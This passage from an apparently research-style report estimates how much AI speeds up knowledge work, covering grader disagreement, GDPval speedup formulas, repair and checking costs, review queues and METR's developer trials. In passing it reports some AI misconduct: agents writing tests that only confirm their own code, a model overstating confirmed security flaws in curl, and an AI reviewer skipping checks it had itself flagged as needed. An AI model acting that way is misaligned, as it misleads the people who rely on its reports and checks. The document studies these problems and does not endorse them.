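Unless a study ignores quality or uses tasks with known right answers, its result depends on graders, who often disagree. Three people graded each text in the writing trial, and the correlation between two graders' scores averaged only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging several graders' scores gives a more reliable measure. By a standard formula, the average score from three such graders would have a correlation of about 0.70 with the average from three others.

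Random disagreement mostly cancels out in an average grade over hundreds of texts, but not in a pass rate. Suppose that people working alone meet the bar 20% of the time and people with AI 80% of the time, and that graders get one verdict in ten wrong at random. The measured rates will be 26% and 74%, so a fourfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. Systematic disagreement is worse because more data doesn't reduce it. If graders like fluent writing more than clients do, they will grade every text from a language model slightly too high.

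One objection to strict bars is that people often don't meet them either. The consultants who worked without AI were wrong 16% of the time. The unaided professionals in Merali's experiment averaged 3.5 on the analytical tasks, well below the 5 needed for a bonus. Roughly half of human work must fail a bar of "better than an average worker," so AI's 27% pass rate in Mertens and colleagues' study should be compared with about 50%, not 100%. If AI halves the time per task and passes 27% of the time, the formula for a minimum standard gives a speedup of 0.54 when people always pass, and 1.08 when they pass half the time.

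This seems right, and it means that a study should grade unaided work by the same standard, ideally without telling the graders which work is unaided. But a model's work can fall short even under a fair comparison. The researcher in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also worried about fairness, since human writers get comments from colleagues before they publish. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore got two rounds of feedback on an article, about forty comments in all, but the researcher still preferred to start again from scratch.

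The result can depend on which human the AI is compared with. In the November test, Hong found that two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects of its employees. An organization that would otherwise have hired a contractor could count that as a pass.

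## The time it takes to repair AI output

When AI output falls short of the quality bar, the speedup depends on how long the repair takes. GDPval, the source of the hundredfold figure, reports how long an expert takes, how long a model takes, how long it takes to review a draft, and the chance that the draft is good enough, all for the same tasks. Those figures give speedups from about 1.1 to 3.6, depending on what a person has to do with a bad draft.

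### GDPval's tasks and graders

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to consult, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The speed figures come from a subset of 220 tasks that OpenAI has published.

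Other professionals in the same occupation graded the model by comparing its work with the human expert's, without knowing which was which. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a win rate of 39%. That figure seems to include ties, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins and ties combined and 35.5% for clear wins.

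The quality bar is therefore the work of an experienced professional, as judged by another. This standard is demanding but not very precise, since two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

### Three speed ratios

The experts reported taking 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the naive speed ratio is 404 ÷ 4.5, or about 90. OpenAI's announcement of the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), gives a ratio of roughly 100 for leading models.

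Patwardhan and colleagues call their second ratio "try 1 time, then fix it." An expert asks for one draft and reviews it, then either uses it or does the whole task by hand:

> one-try speedup = H ÷ (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

H is the expert's time for the task, M the model's time, R the review time and w the win rate. Review took 109 minutes, and with a win rate of 39% the expert has to redo 61% of the drafts:

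> 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 404 ÷ 360 = 1.12

The expert saves about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

For the third ratio, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. At a win rate of 39% this takes 2.6 drafts on average, and each one costs 113.5 minutes of running and review time:

> repeated-try speedup = H ÷ ((M + R) ÷ w) = 404 ÷ 291 = 1.39

Patwardhan and colleagues give all three ratios for four OpenAI models:

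| Model | Win rate | Naive ratio | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The naive ratio reverses the correct ranking of these models. GPT-4o finishes in little more than a minute, but an expert who used it this way would lose time, because reviewing each draft takes 109 minutes and seven out of eight drafts fail. With GPT-5's running time, a model has to win more than 28% of the time to save the expert time. At that rate, the 113.5 minutes spent on a draft equal the time the expert would need for the task multiplied by the chance of not having to do it. Below that rate, asking for more drafts loses more time.

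The repeated-try ratio assumes that every new draft has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the speedup, because a real expert would correct the prompt after a bad draft and review the next one faster. The assumption could also overstate the speedup. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, a second draft would waste time and the best achievable speedup would be 1.12.

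Using averages in the one-try formula causes a similar problem. Models won more often on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones, so the tasks that experts have to redo are longer than average. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model wins 50% of those, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 28%. The average time is still 404 minutes and the average win rate is still 39%, but the speedup falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

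### What a failed draft costs

When a draft loses the comparison, the formula counts the full 404 minutes for the expert to redo the task from scratch. It doesn't include repairing the draft, despite the words "then fix it." Of the 360 minutes in the denominator, 246 are for redoing the task, 109 are for review and fewer than five are for the model.

Lijo leaves open how long a fix takes. At worst, fixing a failed draft takes as long as doing the task from scratch, so the speedup is again 1.12. At best, the fix takes no time and only running and review time remain, so the speedup is 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56. GDPval's data can't narrow this range. The upper limit doesn't depend on the win rate, and even a model that answered instantly would raise it only to 3.7, because the expert still has to read every draft.

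The true figure for GPT-5 is probably well above the bottom of the range. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, which are usually much quicker to fix than a wrong analysis. Patwardhan and colleagues also had a second group of experts review the losing drafts. Their most common verdict was that the draft was acceptable but the human's was better. They judged that the model had actually won in 23% of cases, and rated about 29% of the losing drafts as bad or catastrophic. If an employer accepts everything except that 29%, the expert has to redo only 18% of all drafts, and the speedup is 2.2. Accepting any usable draft is a lower bar than requiring it to match the work of an expert with 14 years of experience, but it is closer to what many employers need.

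The formula also omits the review that human work needs. If someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each task an expert completes, including those redone after a bad AI draft, the unaided time rises to 513 minutes and the assisted time to 426. The speedup is then 1.20, and its upper limit rises to 4.5. An expert's own work would also fail review sometimes, which would raise the speedup a little more.

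Accounting for other things the formula omits would lower the estimate. The formula has no term for briefing, because every GDPval task comes with a complete written request. Spending half an hour writing that request would reduce 1.12 to 1.04. A shorter request would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft. The second group of experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts, or nearly one in 50 of all drafts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed one of those, the time lost could be far more than 404 minutes.

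### Newer models

Win rates have risen a lot since GPT-5. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025 and worked more than 11 times as fast as the experts. That means it ran for up to 37 minutes, eight times as long as GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but no running times.

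Putting these rates into the one-try formula gives the following speedups under different assumptions about how long a person takes to repair a failed draft. Expert and review times are the same as before, and GPT-5.5 has the same running time as GPT-5.2.

| Repair time, as a share of doing the task by hand | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (redo from scratch) | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.95 |
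| 50% | 1.71 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| 25% | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.51 |
| 0% (no repair time) | 3.56 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the naive ratio fell from 90 to 11, while the one-try speedup rose from 1.12 to 1.53. With repeated tries, the speedup rose from 1.39 to 1.97, and it reached 2.35 for GPT-5.5. The repair assumption matters much less for better models because fewer of their drafts need repair. Changing it moves the result by more than a factor of three for GPT-5, but by less than half for GPT-5.5.

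The upper limit is lower for the newer models only because the formula counts the time they take to run as the expert's time. An expert who does other work while the model runs would have a speedup of 1.8 with GPT-5.2 and 2.4 with GPT-5.5, even when redoing every failed draft from scratch.

The speedup also depends heavily on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 won outright in 49.8% of comparisons, and if the expert redid every tied task, the speedup would fall from 1.53 to 1.16. But the expert would have little reason to redo those tasks, since a tie means that the draft is as good as what the expert would produce.

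This calculation isn't possible for the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) replaces the win rate against experts with a score on GDPval-AA, a version of the test that ranks models against each other. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. By the standard Elo formula, it should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time, but that doesn't show how often an expert could use a draft from Opus 5.5.

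### Code that passes its tests

In programming, a common quality bar is a set of automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check its results. Tests are easy to run and consistent, but they don't cover everything a project's maintainers require before accepting a change.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed those developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions in full, as a project would before merging the code (making it part of the project). None were ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

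| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five faults. Except for faults in the main function, they were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them, though four submissions are too few to compare closely.

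METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an AI agent's submission ready to merge, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These are METR's rough judgments, not measurements or estimates by the projects' developers. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed all 26 test cases and did the same thing as the human one. But it was longer, didn't use a suitable existing function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes.

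The two projects have strict standards for such things, and METR expects agents to do better where standards are looser. The agent was also fairly basic.

In a later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the test in which AI fixes bugs in open-source software. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They did not know which changes came from AI.

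The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had been good enough the first time. METR therefore treats 68% as the best achievable score, so a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests would still not be merged. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, or 35 points without the adjustment. (In terms of time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to 8.)

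Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the bug at all. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, one of the most common faults in the earlier study, so a real project would probably have rejected more.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the share of mergeable code is likely to be higher now. It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is closing. Test scores rose faster in METR's data, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and it shrank by more than half when METR counted only models that were the best when released. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the study's benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their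 solutions in training.

### Partial credit

None of the 15 submissions in METR's first study were ready to merge, so if a failed draft counts as worthless, the agent would have slowed developers down on every task. But with 42 minutes of repair, compared with 78 minutes of work by hand, the agent saves time if briefing, waiting and checking take less than 36 minutes in total. If they took 15 minutes, the speedup would be 1.4. For code that passed the tests, 26 minutes of repair and the same 15 minutes of overhead would give a speedup of 1.9.

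Giving partial credit means counting the repair time in place of the full redo:

> speedup = H ÷ (M + R + (1 − w) × F)

F is the average time to bring a failed draft up to the quality bar. GDPval's one-try formula is the special case where F equals H.

A pass rate is a poor guide to F. In METR's first study, one of the agent's submissions failed the tests because it overlooked a special case, and METR estimated that it would take 20 minutes to repair. Another did its main job correctly but needed 30 minutes of work on missing tests, documentation and formatting. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly moved, but many of the failures shifted from code that failed the tests to code that passed them but was badly written, which probably made them quicker to repair.

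METR's maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Even when changes rated at least 80% counted as passing, the models' scores were still roughly half of what the tests implied, after the same kind of adjustment for human changes. This suggests that many of the rejected changes weren't close to mergeable. The ratings also don't measure repair time, since the last 20% of a change can take much more than 20% of the work.

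Using a bad draft can take more time than writing from scratch if a person tries to repair it first and then gives up. A researcher at Epoch AI wrote about forty comments on a model's article and then preferred to start over, so the time spent commenting was wasted. The time for a full redo is the upper limit only if the reviewer recognizes right away that the draft is hopeless.

On the other hand, the agent can help with the repairs. The agents in both METR studies had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after comments from reviewers. METR points out that some faults need only a short comment, such as telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. If a developer could replace the 42 minutes of repairs with 5 minutes of writing comments and 10 minutes of a second review, the speedup with 15 minutes of overhead would rise from 1.4 to 2.6.

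## The cost of checking

Even a perfect draft takes time to check, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which drafts are wrong. On GDPval, reviewing every draft keeps GPT-5's speedup below about 3.6x.

Users can also save time by checking the AI's output less, which looks like a gain if only time is measured. Whether it is a real gain depends on how often the AI is wrong, how long an error takes to find, and how much harm an undetected error does. Lijo combines these factors in a small mathematical model.

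### The break-even defect cost

Lijo starts with two measurements: the time AI saves, and the excess escaped defects, which are the extra errors in finished work when people use AI. Measuring the second takes an audit of work done with and without AI, by someone who doesn't know which is which. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even defect cost:

> break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

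Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, or 600 for each extra defect. Using AI therefore saves time overall only if an extra defect takes less than 600 minutes, on average, to deal with later. A wrong color on a slide takes far less time than that, but a wrong figure in a memo to the board might not.

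The rule reverses when AI makes people slower but more accurate. AI is then worth using only if a defect costs more than the break-even figure.

The break-even time can be low, as it was in the consulting trial. Consultants with GPT-4 alone saved 6.8 minutes but were wrong 13.9 percentage points more often than those without AI, which gives a break-even time of 49 minutes. It was 47 minutes for those who also had the prompt guide. AI was worth using on that problem only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer within about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that.

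### How much checking is worth doing

In the checking model, a draft contains an error with probability q. A reader needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, and each further minute has the same chance of turning it up as the one before. After V minutes of checking:

> chance of having found the error = 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>

Repairing an error takes R minutes if the reader finds it, while a missed error adds c minutes later. With P minutes of briefing, L minutes of waiting and V minutes of checking, Amdahl's law limits the speedup over an unaided time of H minutes to H ÷ (P + L + V). The reader chooses V, so the limit depends on how much a sensible person checks.

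One more minute of checking finds the error with probability (q ÷ κ) × e<sup>−V/κ</sup>, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The reader should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. Solving for V gives:

> best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q\*), where q\* = κ ÷ (c − R)

If the AI's error rate, q, is below the threshold q\*, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 if it is missed, so q\* is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to several error rates.

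| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Errors that escape | Minutes of checking, repair and later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% | 11.6 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.3% | 0 | 0.3% | 1.8 |

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in errors saves the same 11.5 minutes, as long as the AI's work is still worth checking. If the stakes were high enough that checking was still worthwhile at a 0.1% error rate, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would save as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%.

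In the third column, a calibrated worker, meaning one who knows the AI's true error rate, leaves the same share of errors in the finished work whether 30% or 1% of the drafts are wrong. This is because the worker stops checking sooner when the AI is better. The finished work contains fewer errors only once the AI's error rate falls below the threshold.

Making errors easier to find saves time and improves quality. Suppose the AI cites a page number for every figure, and this halves the time needed to find an error, to 2.5 minutes. At a 10% error rate, checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of errors that escape falls by half.

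### Trusting an AI too much

Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes only 1% do. The worker then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Less checking and fewer repairs save about 12 minutes per task. But errors escape in 8.5% of tasks instead of 0.85%, which adds about 46 minutes of later correction per task. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per task, even though anyone timing the worker would see a gain.

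A worker who trusts the AI ten times too little loses only 7 minutes. The worker spends 11.5 more minutes checking but saves about 4.5 minutes by missing fewer errors. Checking too much is therefore safer than checking too little when the error rate is uncertain.

Stopping checks altogether takes evidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. Showing this with 95% confidence would require auditing 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors.

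These exact results depend on the model's assumptions that each draft has at most one error that matters and that repairs always work. Real errors can come in groups, and a repair can add new ones. In the model, the reader also sets a checking time in advance and uses all of it, even after finding an error. If the reader stops early instead, the share that escapes is no longer constant: it is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are. The logarithm depends on the assumption that each minute of checking is equally likely to find a remaining error. When Lijo tried other patterns, the logarithmic rule failed, but too much trust still never made the work slower or better.

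The assumption most likely to be wrong in an office is that the worker cares about the full 600 minutes lost to an escaped error, because somebody else often spends them. If the error takes up only 60 minutes of the worker's own time, the worker's threshold for checking rises to 10%. Skipping the check on an AI that is wrong one time in ten then makes sense for the worker but not for the employer. This also makes the consulting trial hard to interpret, because the consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much or may have had little reason to check in an experiment. Lijo notes that the published data can't distinguish these explanations.

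### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and Lijo had altered some briefs to make one figure wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only when more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

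When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10% upward it checked everything. The log formula describes the average amount of checking reasonably well but not the individual reviews.

In the test of excessive trust, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but the AI reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. By the time estimates in the instructions, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes later. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

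The experiment tested one AI model, not people. The model's instructions stated both costs, and people rarely know either one. The errors were also artificial, because the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none of its own in 140 briefs. Reviewing its unaltered drafts was therefore a waste. The two models together were no more accurate than Sonnet writing the briefs alone, but they cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

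### Queues for review

When several people share the checking, a slow review also delays the work waiting behind it. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that handles randomly arriving tasks one at a time. Without AI, a task averages an hour, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing each draft, but review misses an error in 15% of drafts, and each of these takes a long time to repair later. Including repairs, the average is 51 minutes per task, 15% less than without AI.

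The average wait before work starts on a task follows a standard formula from queueing theory:

> average wait = arrival rate × average squared task time ÷ (2 × share of time the team is free)

Because the formula squares the times, a three-hour task adds nine times as much to the wait as a one-hour task. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than 76% of the time without it, because the time AI saves reduces the wait more when the team is busier.

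The slowdown in this example is small. A task takes about 93 minutes, including the wait, with or without AI, and AI adds at most about a minute to the total at any load. Rarer but longer repairs would cause a larger slowdown. If 5% of tasks came back and each took seven hours to fix, the average work time would still be 51 minutes, but the wait would be 80 minutes and the total 131.

AI can also help an overloaded team keep up with its work if review and expected repairs together take less time than doing the task by hand. If 11 one-hour tasks arrive every ten hours, the team keeps falling further behind. Using AI for at least 61% of them would let it keep up.

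When drafts queue for review, a minute spent on one delays all those behind it, so reviewers in a busy team have reason to let more drafts through unread. In one example by Bartolucci and Vivo, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the risk below which reviewers skip a draft rises from 11% to 33%. They chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, and the paper has no data from real teams.

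### Review times after companies adopt AI

Software companies record when each proposed change (a pull request) enters and leaves review. A change may spend most of the time in between waiting, so these records don't measure how long reviewers worked.

The most detailed evidence comes from one company that told its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

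| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

After adjusting for size, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure could still miss defects that surface slowly or that nobody fixes by reversing the change. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the comparison isn't randomized.

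Developers also do the reviewing, and the hours they spend on it reduce their own output. A count of finished changes per developer therefore already accounts for review time, but not for the harm from less careful reviews.

Other sources report much larger delays. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that median review time rose 441.5% between low and high AI adoption. The underlying data, described in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), cover 22,000 developers and also show 31% more changes going through without any review. Faros sells software for tracking engineering teams. Teams or periods with high adoption may also differ in other ways. *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), rates the figures as medium-quality evidence from a vendor.

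According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton uses records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) describes what appears to be the same paper and reports that review time rose 49% at firms using AI coding agents, with up to 30% more code. Both accounts are second-hand.

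The increases of 20%, 49% and 441% measure different things. He and colleagues compare changes made in the same month, so their 20% leaves out any delay that a longer queue adds to every change. Their figure is the best controlled of the three, but it probably underestimates the total delay. All three figures show an increase, but the size of the effect on a typical company remains uncertain.

Delays like these may help explain why AI tools increase finished software less than they increase code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) finds, from data on more than 100,000 developers, that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. The paper attributes the difference to human bottlenecks, of which review is only one. A release can also contain more changes than before, so 30% may understate the gain.

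### Work that is cheap to verify

Some work needs little human checking. A program can measure how fast another program runs, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof. Michels and colleagues conclude that AI's success at a programming task depends less on the task's difficulty than on whether there is a complete specification to check the result against.

Even an unreliable model can be useful if checking its work takes little of a person's time. Suppose a person needs four hours to make a program run faster, and an AI succeeds on one attempt in twenty. If a person has to spend 30 minutes judging each attempt, twenty attempts take ten hours, which is longer than doing the work without the AI. If an automatic test picks out the successful attempt, the person spends 15 minutes briefing the AI and perhaps 30 reading the result, for a speedup of 5.3. Letting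 the AI make a hundred attempts would use more computing power but no more of the person's time.

Automatic checks cover only what somebody thought to specify. A proof checker can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem, so a person still has to read the theorem statement. Tests can be too weak. Michels and colleagues cite an audit in which about one in five bug fixes from leading AI agents that passed the tests were wrong. Having the AI write the tests doesn't remove the problem, because it tends to write tests that confirm what its code already does.

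### How far AI can take over review

AI review can reduce human review work without replacing it. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. At Meta, an automated system approves code changes that meet strict criteria for low risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the median review time for these changes was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed, though low-risk changes would probably have been quicker to review anyway.

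AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which people have to investigate. When Anthropic's Mythos model examined the widely used program curl in May 2026, it reported five security flaws as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one. Other AI tools have helped curl's developers fix more than a hundred problems, so the investigation can be worth the time. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed staff at one large company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews.

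Another approach is to have the AI show people which parts of its output to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork and calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep remaining errors under 1%.

| What the AI provides | Share a person must check | Setups that stayed under 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100% | 20 of 20 |
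| Answers with sources and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, after checking its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Stated confidence halves the checking because people can skip the answers the AI is surest about. Self-checking adds little and takes 2.3 times as long as giving the answers alone. This was a small test by one researcher, who didn't time any people. The 1% limit also failed in some setups, even with the sources and confidence.

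Lijo's formula suggests why a moderately good AI reviewer saves so little time. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the AI reviewer catches half of those errors, the best human checking time falls only from 12.3 minutes to 8.9. The AI reviewer would have to catch about 92% of the errors for people to stop checking. Even 8.9 minutes is optimistic if the errors the AI misses are also the hardest for people to find.

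An AI that reviews its own code may repeat the mistake that caused an error. The practice is already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which 47% of respondents said their organizations have AI agents review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

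## Timing developers who use AI: the METR trials

Briefing, checking and repair are hard to measure separately, but a trial can measure them together by timing people until their work meets the quality bar. METR ran two such trials with open-source developers, who write software that anyone can read and reuse. In the first, in early 2025, AI made the developers slower. The second, which began in August 2025, suggests that newer AI made developers faster, but METR considers the data too unreliable to show by how much.

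### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial. In it, 16 developers worked on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task.

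The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of them and not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those were leading models at the time but are now far behind.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speedup factor of 0.84. Nearly everyone involved had expected AI to save time.

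| Estimate | Change in task time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' estimate was 39 percentage points away from the measured result even after they had finished the work. They overestimated their speedup by about half. METR (2026) cites this gap in its survey of technical workers. The figure comes from 16 people using tools that were new to many of them, so 40 points should not be subtracted from every survey result.

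The developers did have some sense of where AI would help. On tasks where they had predicted time savings of a third or more, AI didn't slow them down. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

Screen recordings show where some of the lost time went. On tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. According to Becker and colleagues, one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and solving it by hand. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks a developer had done often, probably because experts have less to gain from help and know things about the code that nobody has written down.

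Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. They think the AI tools of the time could have greatly sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to help in the setting they studied.

### One participant's account

Domenic Denicola maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. In an essay on domenic.me, Denicola describes spending 31 hours on 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI, over weekends in March and April 2025.

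AI made repetitive work more fun for Denicola, who could treat it as a game of getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible. But Denicola's notes after each task record a lot of wasted time. The agent did not follow the project's conventions when it wrote tests, and it got stuck in loops on trivial errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would not implement one feature without adding a made-up constant. Writing one large batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the hour Denicola had predicted. On the tasks without AI, Denicola sat down and coded, and the screen recording discouraged distractions.

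A common objection to the trial is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Denicola doubts that this explains much, because the agent wasn't hard to learn. METR's data show no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer initially known to have more experience than that seemed faster with AI, but a second developer later reported over 100 hours too, and including that person's tasks reduces the apparent gain to about zero.

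### What counted as finished

METR handled quality by using each project's own standards. A developer submitted the finished change to the project, usually had it reviewed by another developer, and made the corrections the reviewer asked for. The developer recorded the time spent before and after the review, and METR added the two, so the total included the time spent fixing a sloppy first version.

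Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. About 12% of the changes had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so METR used the average correction time for those. Assuming an extra hour for the unreviewed changes in one group and none in the other still gives a slowdown of 14% to 23% with AI.

METR also paid developers $150 an hour instead of a bonus per task. A bonus might have tempted them to lower their standards or split their work into smaller pieces. Earlier field studies had found that AI raised counts of code or finished changes by 14–51%, but such counts can rise without more work getting done, for example when developers split a task. One of Denicola's tasks with AI produced five pull requests, which would have counted as five pieces of work. METR's developers had to define their tasks before the coin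 flip, so dividing a task differently afterward couldn't make them look more productive.

Although the list of tasks was fixed, developers could still do more or less work within each one. With AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work, though this difference could be due to chance. The longer code might have done more, or just done the same thing less concisely. A few developers said AI led them to make improvements they would otherwise have skipped. If that was common, the 19% figure overstates the slowdown, because developers got more done in the extra time. But the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which suggests that growing tasks didn't cause the slowdown.

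The trial also left out reviewers' time, which AI can increase, and nobody checked the merged code for defects that review had missed. Becker and colleagues say mistakes are rare in code that these projects accept. But the standard for accepting code can't have been equally strict everywhere. Denicola is jsdom's only active maintainer, so that project has fewer people to catch a mistake.

### Three ways to average

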